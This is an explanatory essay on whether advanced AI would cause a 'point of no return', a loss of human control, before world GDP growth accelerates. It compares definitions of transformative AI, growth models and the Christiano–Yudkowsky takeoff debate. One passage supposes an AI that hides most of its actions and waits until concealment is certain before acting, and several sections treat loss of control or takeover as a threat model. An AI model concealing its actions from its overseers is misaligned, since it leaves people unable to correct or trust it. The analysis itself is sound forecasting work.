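# Whether AI transforms the world before it accelerates GDP

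## GDP growth and the two events in question

Advanced AI could cause people to lose the ability to steer how its arrival turns out, and it could make the world economy grow much faster than it does now. Forecasters disagree about which would happen first. The order matters in practice because many of them use a jump in economic growth to date "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

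The loss of steering ability is called the "point of no return". In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, an essay first posted in December 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defines it as "the day we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk", with no reference to output or income. He adds that it would probably be a period rather than a single day. It could come when a dangerous system goes into use, when its training ends, or years earlier, if weaker systems have already sent events out of control.

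A growth acceleration is a sustained rise in economic growth to well above its historical rate, though authors use different thresholds. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, defines "explosive growth" as world economic growth of more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. Kokotajlo quotes a similar standard from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable.

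Suppose a government holds back its strictest AI rules until world growth passes 6 percent. This plan is sensible if growth accelerates several years before any point of no return, because the government avoids responding to a false alarm and still has time to act. If the point of no return comes first, the rules will take effect too late to do much.

The same assumption determines how much a forecaster should learn from slow growth. Kokotajlo reports that people told him that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50 percent chance by 2032 must also give close to a 50 percent chance to world growth of 8 percent a year by 2025. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world growth in 2025 at 3.5 percent, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). As an invented example, take a forecaster who starts at 50 percent and assumes that growth would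 have stayed under 8 percent in any world without such AI. If she thought that transformative AI by 2032 would bring a 90 percent chance of 8 percent growth by 2025, Bayes' rule lowers her forecast to 9 percent. If she thought that chance was only 10 percent, her forecast falls to 47 percent. Two people can therefore reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same growth figure.

### What the growth figures measure

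Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the total value that producers in a country add in a year. Value added is what a producer sells minus what it buys from other producers. A baker who buys flour for one dollar and sells the bread for three adds two dollars, so statisticians count the flour only once. Real GDP corrects for changes in prices. If the money value of output rises 7 percent while prices rise 4 percent, real GDP grows by about 3 percent. Statisticians weight goods by their prices, so a useful product that is free adds little to GDP.

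Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' GDP. To add these in a common unit, Our World in Data uses the "international dollar", a hypothetical currency that buys in every country what one US dollar bought in the United States in 2021.

World GDP growth changes little even when growth in one large country changes a lot. The IMF expects the United States to grow 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027. In 2001 the country produced about 21 percent of world output, according to the historical estimates discussed below. With that share, doubling American growth to 4.6 percent would raise world growth by only about half a percentage point, slightly more than the drop the IMF expects from 2025 to 2026 (from 3.5 percent to 3.1). In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of his essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo agrees that the GDP of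 the most advanced countries is a better gauge than GWP, because growth should pick up in a few countries first, but he thinks most of his argument still holds.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. Economists calculate it as a remainder:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital share × capital growth) − (labour share × labour growth)

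The shares are the fractions of national income that go to owners of capital (about one third) and to workers (about two thirds). If output grows 3 percent in a year while capital grows 3 percent and labour 1.5 percent, capital and labour each contribute 1 percentage point of growth, and the remaining point is TFP growth. TFP growth includes the effects of better technology, better management and measurement errors.

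AI could raise output growth without raising TFP growth, even though TFP is a natural place to look for its effects. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines become good enough to replace workers entirely. Machines can then build more machines, and in the simplest case output grows exponentially through capital accumulation alone, with no further technological progress after the initial breakthrough. An economist who watched only TFP could see nothing unusual while output grew rapidly.

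AI can also raise GDP before it does any useful work, because data centres and chips count as investment in the countries that produce and install them. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026) reported that the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called investment in AI infrastructure a key factor in keeping world growth near 3 percent. AI is already raising growth in this weak sense, but the dispute over whether transformation or faster growth comes first concerns a larger, sustained rise that comes from what AI systems do once they are running.

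### Doubling times and the long record

Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. An economy that grows at a rate g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 2 percent that is 35 years, at 10 percent about 7, at 30 percent about 2.6, and at 100 percent one year. Even 2 percent a year multiplies output by almost 20 if it lasts 150 years. The economist Anton Korinek writes in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, that living standards in the advanced economies have risen about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution.

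The standard long-run record of world GDP comes from the economic historian Angus Maddison. In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, Maddison (2003) estimates that world GDP grew about 3.6-fold between AD 1 and 1700, and about a hundredfold between 1700 and 2001. The table compares the growth rates implied by his figures with those discussed in the debate about AI.

| Growth a year | Time to double | Where the rate occurs |
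|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | about 900 years | World, AD 1–1700 |
| 0.5% | about 130 years | World, 1700–1820 |
| 1.5% | about 47 years | World, 1820–1913 |
| 2% | 35 years | Near the IMF's forecast for the United States |
| 3% | 23 years | World, 1913–2001, and near the IMF's forecast for 2026 |
| 4.9% | 14 to 15 years | World, 1950–73, the fastest period in the record |
| 10% | 7 years | Near Japan's rate in 1950–73 (9.3%) |
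| 19% | 4 years | First stage of a test for slow takeoff (explained below) |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Explosive growth |
| 100% | 1 year | Second stage of the same test |

The early rows are less reliable than the later ones. Maddison warns that estimates for the years before 1820 rest on weaker documentation and more conjecture, and accounts of long-run growth differ on when it sped up. His totals show faster growth already in the eighteenth century. *The Maddison Project* (2024), from the Groningen Growth and Development Centre, which hosts the successor to his database, describes pockets of growth before 1820 but dates the start of the world economy's acceleration to after that year. A discussion published by Equitable Growth, a research group in Washington, adds that estimates of this kind don't explicitly account for the benefit of new kinds of goods.

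Population growth also contributed to the rise. Between 1973 and 2001, world GDP grew 3.05 percent a year. Population growth accounted for 1.62 percentage points of that, and growth in output per person accounted for most of the rest.

The historical record supports two opposite extrapolations. Davidson notes that GDP per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while the growth of gross world product has accelerated greatly over the past 10,000. A forecaster who starts from the 150 years expects steady growth to continue and wants strong reasons to believe otherwise, while one who starts from the 10,000 years regards steady growth as a recent episode. Trammell and Korinek lean towards the longer view, at least on whether another acceleration is possible. Growth accelerated once, with the Industrial Revolution, and they see no reason to insist that it cannot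 do so again. The history does not show when that would happen, though, and a world growth rate of even 10 percent would be twice the highest rate for any period in Maddison's table.

### Three dates that are easy to confuse

In a statement such as "AI will transform growth in 2035," the date can mean the year AI systems become able to raise growth, the year growth rises, or the year published statistics show the rise.

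Cotra defines transformative AI by the effect the software would have on growth if people used it wherever it was profitable. A forecaster who expects transformative AI in 2035 on this definition is therefore not predicting 30 percent growth in 2035. Deployment takes time because firms have to design products around the new systems, test them, build factories and chip plants, and compete with established companies that have already paid their fixed costs. Kokotajlo suggests that the effect on gross world product could trail the capability by several years.

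Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a test based on economic growth for whether AI "takeoff" is slow. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability or effect. Christiano counts it as slow if world output doubles within some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A comment under *Heretical thoughts on AI*, an essay by Eli Dourado, quotes Christiano's related prediction that an eight-year doubling, which means growth of about 9 percent a year, will also come before a two-year one. On this account, the world would go through a long stretch of growth far outside the historical range before the most extreme phase began, and people could observe that growth as it happened if the figures were published in time.

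GDP figures arrive late. Our World in Data last updated its long series in July 2026, with data through 2025. The next update was due in July 2027, so a change that began in January 2026 would first appear in that series about eighteen months later. Other sources are faster. National statistical offices publish quarterly estimates, which they later revise, and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) comes out every spring and fall. But its numbers for the current year are forecasts that rest on assumptions. The October 2026 edition assumed, among other things, that the boom in AI demand would moderate.

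One high reading also doesn't establish a trend, since an economy can grow fast for a year because it is recovering from a recession. If systems able to double world growth existed in 2030 and growth rose in 2033, an annual series with the same timetable would show the first high year in July 2034 and the third in July 2036. A government that insisted on three years of evidence would act six years after the capability appeared. Delay matters more when the economy is growing faster, because over eighteen months output rises by about 4.5 percent at an annual growth rate of 3 percent and by nearly half at 30 percent.

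### The possible orders and the four main views

With the two events and their dates kept apart, the possible outcomes are these:

- The point of no return comes first, and growth accelerates afterwards.
- Growth accelerates first, and the point of no return follows.
- Both come at about the same time.
- Growth accelerates and people keep their ability to steer.
- People lose that ability and measured growth never accelerates.
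- Neither event happens.

Accelerating GDP growth gives a usable warning only if it precedes the point of no return by more than the reporting delay plus the time that governments and companies need to respond. If growth accelerates six months before the point of no return, the data for those months will not be out in time. Kokotajlo thinks it reasonably likely that growth will accelerate after the point of no return, but allows that the point of no return could also arrive with the acceleration or years after it.

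There are four main views. The first, which draws on Christiano's picture of a gradual takeoff, is that growth accelerates before the point of no return or at the same time, because AI too weak to take control would already be valuable enough to speed up the world economy. The second, held by Kokotajlo and others, is that the point of no return will probably come first, since gaining decisive influence may take less time and fewer machines than rebuilding the world's production. The third is that growth will rise only modestly for a decade or more. Rinehart (2024), who takes this view in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, maintains that AI can still revolutionise the world. The fourth is that GDP could fail to reflect the transformation even while it is under way, because it measures what people pay for and may give little weight to what AI changes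 most.

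## What it means for AI to transform the world

People who hold these four views often mean different things by "transform". The word can refer to what AI systems can do, how much people use them, how the economy changes, or who is in control afterwards. These changes can happen years apart, so two forecasters who agree about everything that will happen can still give different dates for transformative AI.

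### The comparison with earlier revolutions

Most later authors start from Holden Karnofsky's definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a post for Open Philanthropy. It defines transformative AI as AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial ...". Karnofsky wanted a broader term than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. An AI system could cause such a transition by speeding up one important field of science while remaining worse than people at much else.

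The comparison leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. Under it, AI is transformative if any one of these conditions holds:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, without help, to develop a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could do, without help and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
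- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built on AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

The condition about jobs and wages is the easiest to check, because it specifies a set of tasks and a price. It concerns only what AI can do, so AI could meet it while most employers still paid people to do the work. The condition about scientists also concerns what AI can do, but nobody could confirm it until long afterwards, when people had decided which technology to credit. With surveillance and weapons, the transition could mainly be a change in who holds power.

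In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, and they tended to imagine too small a change. He partly blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", since people who use that phrase usually mean a much smaller change. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution is much larger than the changes that came with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions. Electricity and the internal combustion engine belong to the second industrial revolution, so AI that mattered only as much as electricity would not meet Open Philanthropy's definition.

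Muehlhauser says in a footnote that there is a decent chance that AI will have more or less locked in an impact of this size within the next few decades. He doesn't claim that people will have felt the impact by then.

Later authors also describe the transition as fast. A 2024 draft of a research agenda by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal credits Karnofsky with the idea that it would take much less time than the earlier revolutions, but his definition contains no such requirement. The introduction to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) describes a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution but with far greater speed and scope. In July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a statement called *We Must Act Now* (announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), which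 warns of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame" (quoted in Forbes, 2026). An AI transition that took eighty years could meet Karnofsky's definition without matching what these economists describe.

### Changes in power and changes in work

Some definitions make no historical comparison. One by Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, covers advanced AI "that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), who collected existing definitions in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, object that nobody has said how large a change has to be to count as radical. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for European policymakers by the think tank CFG, uses Dafoe's wording anyway, on the grounds that the alternatives are no clearer.

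Dafoe's definition joins its criteria with "or", so AI needs to meet only one of them. AI that gave one government lasting dominance over all others would count even if nobody's income changed. Someone who accepts this definition can therefore conclude that AI has transformed the world without looking at GDP.

Another approach is to measure the share of human work that AI can do. The investor Vinod Khosla proposed a threshold of AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs, which would be at least 64 percent of all tasks if every job were the same size. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal point out in their draft that the list of human tasks changes as machines take tasks over. Machines have probably taken over more than 80 percent of what people did in 1800, and people moved on to other work.

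Karnofsky avoids that difficulty by using a fixed list of tasks, those of 2016, but a fixed list has its own weakness. If AI took over that work slowly enough, people could move into new jobs, as they did after 1800, and the result might look like a continuation of the last two centuries.

Small changes in wording also shift the date by years. Karnofsky's condition concerns what AI could do. CFG restates it as AI accounting for the majority of full-time jobs, which would be true only after employers had handed the work over. The time between meeting the first condition and meeting the second is part of the deployment lag, the delay between an AI system being able to do something and the effect of it doing so at scale.

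### Levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone responded to the confusion by proposing several levels of transformation. Every level requires what they call practically irreversible change, meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Trying to abolish electricity today, for example, would probably kill a catastrophic number of people by disrupting health care and trade. New incentives can be just as hard to undo. Nuclear weapons permanently changed how great powers weigh the consequences of fighting each other.

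Irreversibility alone is a low bar. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also mention the QWERTY keyboard, which its inventor patented in 1878 and which is now too widespread to replace, yet hardly anyone would say that it transformed the world. They therefore add breadth, the range of areas of life that change, and extremity, the size of the change compared with what is normal for the period. This gives them three levels:

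- Narrowly transformative AI could bring practically irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education. Their historical parallel is the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare.
- Transformative AI could bring practically irreversible change to most important aspects of life and society. A key sign would be a general rise in productivity, and the parallels are electricity and the internal combustion engine.
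- Radically transformative AI would do the same and could also radically change the measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse trends that people had thought practically irreversible. The parallels are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's radical level, and they use the same term for a much smaller change. They also define each level by the change AI could cause, because nobody can be certain in advance what a given system will lead to. By their definitions, AI therefore reaches a level once a technology able to cause that change exists, which may be long before the change happens.

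AI might not pass through the levels in order. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say a sudden advance could have radical effects without smaller ones first as a warning.

The scheme fits some cases in this debate poorly, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone assume for practical reasons that breadth and extremity rise together. If a small group used AI to seize permanent control of one country's army, the change would count as narrow because it began in a single domain, even though it could matter far more to the people living there than a general rise in productivity. They partly concede this, noting that AI surveillance could have much wider effects than their scheme implies if it made authoritarian rule robust.

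### Definitions based on growth

Defining transformative AI by a growth rate gives forecasters a number to check. Cotra defines it as AI that could cause a tenfold acceleration in world growth, "assuming that it is used everywhere that it would be economically profitable", so the definition dates when AI becomes able to cause that acceleration. But nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown if AI had been used that widely.

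Davidson's threshold for explosive growth is 30 percent a year, and the 2024 draft lists it among the proposed markers of transformative AI. Cotra's figure is the same if growth starts at 3 percent a year, but it refers to growth that AI could produce, while Davidson's threshold is met only if the growth happens.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, the finished version of Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's paper (2025), sets a much lower threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger's blog summary (2025), it defines transformative AI as AI that increases total factor productivity (TFP) growth by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages. This more naturally means that TFP growth reaches three to five times the average, though strictly an increase "by" three times the average would take it to four times the average.

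To see what this means for GDP, take the economy from the earlier TFP example, in which output grows 3 percent a year, labour 1.5 percent and TFP 1 percent. If TFP growth triples, output speeds up and firms invest more, until capital grows as fast as output. At that point the TFP formula from the previous section simplifies to:

output growth = 1.5 × TFP growth + labour growth

TFP growth of 3 percent then gives output growth of 6 percent, and TFP growth of 5 percent gives 9 percent. To reach 30 percent, TFP would have to grow by 19 percent a year. AI could therefore be transformative by the economists' definition while the economy grew at less than a third of the explosive rate.

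This calculation assumes that workers keep their share of income. Under full automation, as in Trammell and Korinek's models, the TFP definition could miss one of the most dramatic changes that AI might bring.

The same economists, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, also describe transformative AI by its abilities. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, they say they asked speakers at a September 2025 conference to assume a technology like the "country of geniuses in a data center" described by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It would consist of millions of systems at or above the level of the world's brightest people in virtually all cognitive domains, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as any human. This is a reasonable starting point for a conference on economic effects because it doesn't specify what those effects would be. But AI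 could reach this level of ability years before TFP growth tripled.

People have proposed similar tests for AGI. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists growth of 10 percent a year in world GDP, citing a February 2025 press report on remarks by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The briefing also lists $100 billion in profits. A purely financial threshold like this may be a poor measure of change in the world, since the largest technology companies already earn roughly that much in a year.

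### One timeline with many arrival dates

These definitions refer to four kinds of event: AI systems gaining an ability, people using them, the economy responding, and people losing control. The last is Kokotajlo's point of no return. The table lists a hypothetical sequence of events and the definition each would satisfy.

| Year | What happens | Definition satisfied | What it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
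| 2028 | AI systems match the brightest people in virtually all cognitive fields, and companies can run millions of fast copies | "Country of geniuses" | Capability |
| 2030 | With better robots, AI could do most of the paid work of 2016 at human cost | Work AI could do | Capability |
| 2031 | World growth would be ten times as fast if people used AI wherever it was profitable | Tenfold acceleration | Capability |
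| 2032 | People lose most of their ability to change how AI's arrival turns out | Point of no return | Loss of control |
| 2034 | TFP growth reaches three times its historical average | Three to five times TFP growth | Economic effect |
| 2035 | AI does most of the paid work of 2016 | Work AI does | Use |
| 2036 | World output grows 10 percent | 10 percent growth | Economic effect |
| 2039 | World output grows more than 30 percent | Explosive growth | Economic effect |
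| 2040 | Statisticians publish the figures for 2039 | None | Publication |

People in this world could agree on everything that happened and still date the arrival of transformative AI to 2028, 2039 or several points in between. Someone who waited for published figures would not give a date until 2040, twelve years after the earliest of these.

They would also disagree about whether AI transformed the world before it accelerated GDP. Suppose they all agree that growth has accelerated once it reaches 10 percent, which happens in 2036. The transformation came eight years earlier if it means a country of geniuses, four years earlier if it means the point of no return, one year earlier if it means AI doing most of the work of 2016, and three years later if it means explosive growth. Anyone who uses the same growth threshold for both events makes them simultaneous by definition, so no evidence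 could show that one came first.

Even the speed of the takeoff can look different depending on whether it is judged by growth or by the date people lost control. If output grows 16 percent in 2037, 23 percent in 2038 and 31 percent in 2039, it doubles over the four years from 2036 but never doubles in a single year. That would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, although people lost most of their ability to steer it in 2032. If the point of no return came in 2038 instead, growth would have reached 10 percent two years before it. The table illustrates how the definitions differ and is not evidence for either order.

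### Testing the definitions on history

Nuclear weapons changed the balance of power between states without raising economic growth. The United States first tested one on 16 July 1945 and used one in war three weeks later. An AI technology with a comparable effect on power would be transformative under Dafoe's definition and narrowly transformative under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's, but it would not qualify under any definition based on growth. World output did grow 4.9 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, but mainly because of post-war rebuilding, trade and the spread of existing technology.

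Someone who prefers a growth-based definition can answer that the definition should exclude nuclear weapons. They did not change daily life as the Industrial Revolution did, and in Muehlhauser's charts even the world wars look small beside that revolution. This reply is fair if the aim is to date a change in living standards, but weaker if the aim is to know when governments must act, because governments could not wait for evidence in the GDP figures before making the decisions that shaped the nuclear age.

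The nuclear case also shows that a change can be irreversible without being a point of no return, because people can keep much of their ability to steer what follows. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb, so the change is practically irreversible. Yet governments have since negotiated limits on their arsenals, and none has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

Economies can also grow fast without a new technological era, as Japan's and China's did. Japan grew 9.3 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, enough to multiply its output more than sevenfold. China's official figures show growth of about 10 percent a year for roughly three decades after its reforms began in 1978. Both countries were catching up by investing heavily, moving workers out of farming and adopting technology that richer countries already had. Life in both changed enormously, but a test based on 10 percent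 growth in any one country would have wrongly indicated a transformation on the scale of AGI.

Measuring growth for the whole world removes most of the false alarms from catch-up growth, because one country's catch-up has a limited effect on the total. Measuring TFP within a country doesn't remove them, since TFP also rises when firms adopt methods that others invented. East Asian governments kept control through decades of nearly 10 percent growth, so growth at that rate doesn't have to mean that people have lost control. No large economy has grown 30 percent a year for decades, so there is no comparable evidence for that rate.

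Most of these definitions use the Industrial Revolution as their benchmark, but it would fail several of them. On Maddison's figures, world output grew three times as fast between 1820 and 1913 as it did in 1700–1820, but almost twenty times as fast as the average for AD 1–1700. Whether the Industrial Revolution passes a tenfold test therefore depends on the starting period, and its growth never came near an absolute threshold of 10 or 30 percent a year. Output grew 0.5 percent a year in 1700–1820, a rate that adds only 28 percent in fifty years, so people living through the early decades would have had great difficulty seeing that growth had changed.

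### What a usable definition has to specify

A definition of transformation based on economic growth needs to specify a baseline, a region and a period as well as a number. Ten times the recent world growth rate is about 30 percent a year, while ten times the eighteenth-century rate is 5 percent, close to what the world achieved after 1950. One year of high growth is not enough, and a single country could pass the threshold by growing rapidly as Japan did after the Second World War, without the world being transformed.

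A definition also has to specify how broad the change must be. Military AI could greatly alter who holds power while most people's working lives stay the same. That would count as transforming the world if change in one domain is enough, but not if every important area of life has to change.

People may be unable to undo a change but still able to influence what comes next. Electricity and nuclear weapons are practically irreversible, but people went on making choices about both. A forecaster concerned with loss of control has to specify that people have also lost that influence, because irreversibility alone would include many ordinary technologies.

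The remaining choice is whether the change must be visible. Forecasters can settle who was right about visible changes, such as AI doing most paid work or world output growing 10 percent. Locked-in changes may matter more and come sooner, but people could argue for years about whether one had happened. In the invented timeline, a forecaster who waits for published evidence of explosive growth gets it in 2040, eight years after people lost most of their ability to act on it.

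## The view that growth accelerates first or at the same time

In the invented timeline above, people lose control of how AI turns out four years before world growth reaches 10 percent. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects something closer to the opposite order, because AI too weak to overpower anyone would already be worth using across the economy. In a written discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky goes through the essay passage by passage and rejects most of it.

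### The argument from continuity

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that this earlier AI would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If he is right on both points, the first AI able to overpower humanity will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed enormously.

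Predicting the order of events also requires assuming that people will deploy weaker AI widely before anyone builds stronger AI. Suppose an AI system can run a chip company without help, and two years earlier a weaker one could do nine-tenths of the company's engineering under supervision. The weaker system would be worth a lot of money, so companies would have a strong reason to use it, but two years might not be long enough for the effect to reach GDP.

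Christiano's premise about military capabilities connects growth to control. If the second-best AI is almost as strong in a conflict as the best, a project that pulls slightly ahead can't simply defeat everyone else. He contrasts this with a fast takeoff, in which growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without a period of 30 percent growth in between, and whoever builds the decisive system gains an overwhelming advantage. But his premise also means that weak AI could upset the balance of power just as it starts to raise output, so this view includes the possibility that both happen at the same time.

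A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could be over in a few years, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom would call moderate. According to AI Impacts, a research group, Bostrom's older usage has a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

The human brain looks like a counterexample to this argument. Chimpanzees have brains quite similar to ours, yet they have far less than a tenth of our effect on the planet. Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should improve more steadily. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce a huge range of new abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. He allows that current training methods, which adjust a neural network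 in many small steps, follow a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did.

Yudkowsky's broader objection is that similar technologies can have very different effects. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to earlier AI techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength. A steady improvement in an AI's ability to deceive could also produce a sudden change in its behaviour, because an AI that expects to hide 95 percent of what it is doing has reason to wait until it is certain of hiding everything before it acts.

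He also asks where to find a company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. Amazon took decades to grow, which weakens this example, because an idea can cross a threshold suddenly and still affect the economy gradually. The concealment example is harder to answer because it concerns control directly and the threshold remains however much useful weaker AI there is.

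### The doubling test

Christiano made the disagreement measurable with a test of whether world output doubles over four years, growing about 19 percent a year, before it first doubles in one year. The four years must end before the one year begins. Otherwise, every economy that doubled in a year would pass, because its output would also have doubled over the four years containing that year.

Some people find it hard to picture world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum essay, expresses doubt that AI would show up in GDP well before it became superintelligent. One reply is a short calculation. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for people, so that world output is AI output plus human output. Suppose also that human output stays at 1 while AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output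 reaches 1, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier AI output was only 1/81, so the total was about 1.01 and nearly doubles over the four years before the one-year doubling begins. If human output also grows 3 percent a year, the total more than doubles in those four years.

The answer changes quickly with the assumed speed. The table uses the same calculation, with human output growing 3 percent a year.

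| AI output each year | World output over the four years before its first one-year doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold | Grows 3.1-fold | Slow |
| Triples | Grows 2.2-fold | Slow |
| Quadruples | Grows 1.7-fold | Fast |
| Grows tenfold | Grows 1.3-fold | Fast |

The dividing line is a little above tripling. Whether takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test therefore depends on how fast AI's economic output grows while it is still a small part of the total. That output depends on how widely people use AI as well as on what it can do.

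### Machines that build machines

Growth models explain how the acceleration that Christiano expects could happen. Today, people can save part of their output and turn it into more machines but not into more workers, so each extra machine has fewer people to run it and adds less output than the last. For Trammell and Korinek, the central question is whether AI will let machines substitute for workers closely enough for saving alone to drive growth.

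In their simplest case the replacement is perfect:

output = A × machines + B × workers

Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and B is what one worker produces, in the same unit. The number of workers stays fixed. Let people save a fraction s of output, and let a fraction d of the machines wear out each year. Once machines make nearly everything, the growth rate is

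growth = s × A − d

If an economy has 100 machines, A is 1.2, and no machines wear out, it produces output worth 120 machines in a year. People consume three-quarters of that output and turn the rest into 30 new machines, so the next year begins with 130. Growth is 0.25 × 1.2, or 30 percent a year, without any new inventions. If 5 percent of the machines wear out each year, growth is 25 percent, and output still doubles in about three years.

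The result depends heavily on A, because full automation brings explosive growth only if the machines also produce a lot relative to what they cost. If 100 machines made output worth only 40 machines a year, the same saving rate would give 10 percent growth before subtracting wear on the machines and 5 percent after, which is about how fast the world economy grew between 1950 and 1973.

Automated research can raise A. If A starts at 1.2 and research improves it by 10 percent a year, growth before wear rises from 30 percent to 33 percent in the second year, 36 percent in the third, and 78 percent after ten years. Trammell and Korinek find that, under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving could not fall fast enough to stop the growth rate from rising. They are less confident about the effect of automating research while people still do the production.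 Growth could speed up if researchers can divide the work among very many AI systems, but limits on the research process could also hold it down.

Land and natural resources slow the process without necessarily stopping it. If they receive 5 percent of income, and machines can replace workers in everything else, long-run growth would be 20 times the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), according to Trammell and Korinek's formula. TFP growth of 1 percent a year would then support output growth of 20 percent a year, compared with about 1.5 percent in today's economy with a fixed workforce.

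Partial automation would produce slower growth. Suppose machines can make machines without help, but the goods and services people consume still need human work, with machines contributing one-third of production. If the stock of machines grows 30 percent a year, consumption grows only about 9 percent. Factories and data centres could multiply for years while households experienced a boom roughly like Japan's after the war.

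### The cost of a digital worker

Whether machines would be productive enough is partly a question about the price of computing. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, treat AI systems as digital workers that companies can buy, and calculate how cheap these would have to be. With no technological progress at all, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if building one digital worker costs less than

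$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is again the saving rate. At a saving rate of 20 percent the limit is about $15,000, and at 30 percent it is about $27,000.

To estimate the actual cost, they guess that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and calculate what that much computing would cost on AI chips available in 2023. The answer is about $15,000, so a saving rate of just over 20 percent would be enough. Western countries have saved at that rate, and East Asian countries have saved considerably more.

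The estimate assumes AI software that uses computation as efficiently as the brain. It also neglects depreciation, although Erdil and Besiroglu spread the cost of the chips over only three years. If digital workers last three years, companies have to replace up to a third of them annually, and the saving rate needed for 30 percent growth is higher than the formula gives. Two other assumptions make the calculated rate too high if they are wrong: that chips never improve, and that a digital worker is no better than an average American worker.

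Erdil and Besiroglu also describe two routes to explosive growth that don't depend on this calculation. If AI researchers improve technology, and ideas don't become harder to find too quickly, each increase in output leads to a proportionally larger one. And if companies automated much of the economy within a few years, output could jump even if growth afterwards were ordinary. After reviewing nine counterarguments, they put the chance of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

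### Epoch's GATE simulations

The models so far describe economies in which machines can already do everything. Whether AI transforms the world before it accelerates GDP depends more on what happens while AI can do only some things. *GATE* (2025), a paper by the research organisation Epoch AI, simulates that period. In the simulation, investment buys chips and better algorithms, which allow AI to do more tasks and let companies run more digital workers on each task. Output rises, and part of it is reinvested. Labour gradually becomes something people can accumulate, as in Trammell and Korinek's model. Expanding too fast is expensive, because doubling the capital added in a year more than doubles the cost of adding it.

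Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the model's default settings, world growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected the tasks that people still had to do to hold growth back more.

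They also expected three optional additions to tame the results:

- Investors capture only part of the benefit of research, so they do less of it.
- Investors think there is a 50 percent chance that automation will stall at 30 percent of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over don't move to other tasks, which makes the remaining human work scarcer.

With all three switched on, world output grows about 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and growth becomes explosive only around full automation. At 12 percent a year, output doubles in about six years. That is far above the historical range for the world, but too slow for the four-year doubling in Christiano's test.

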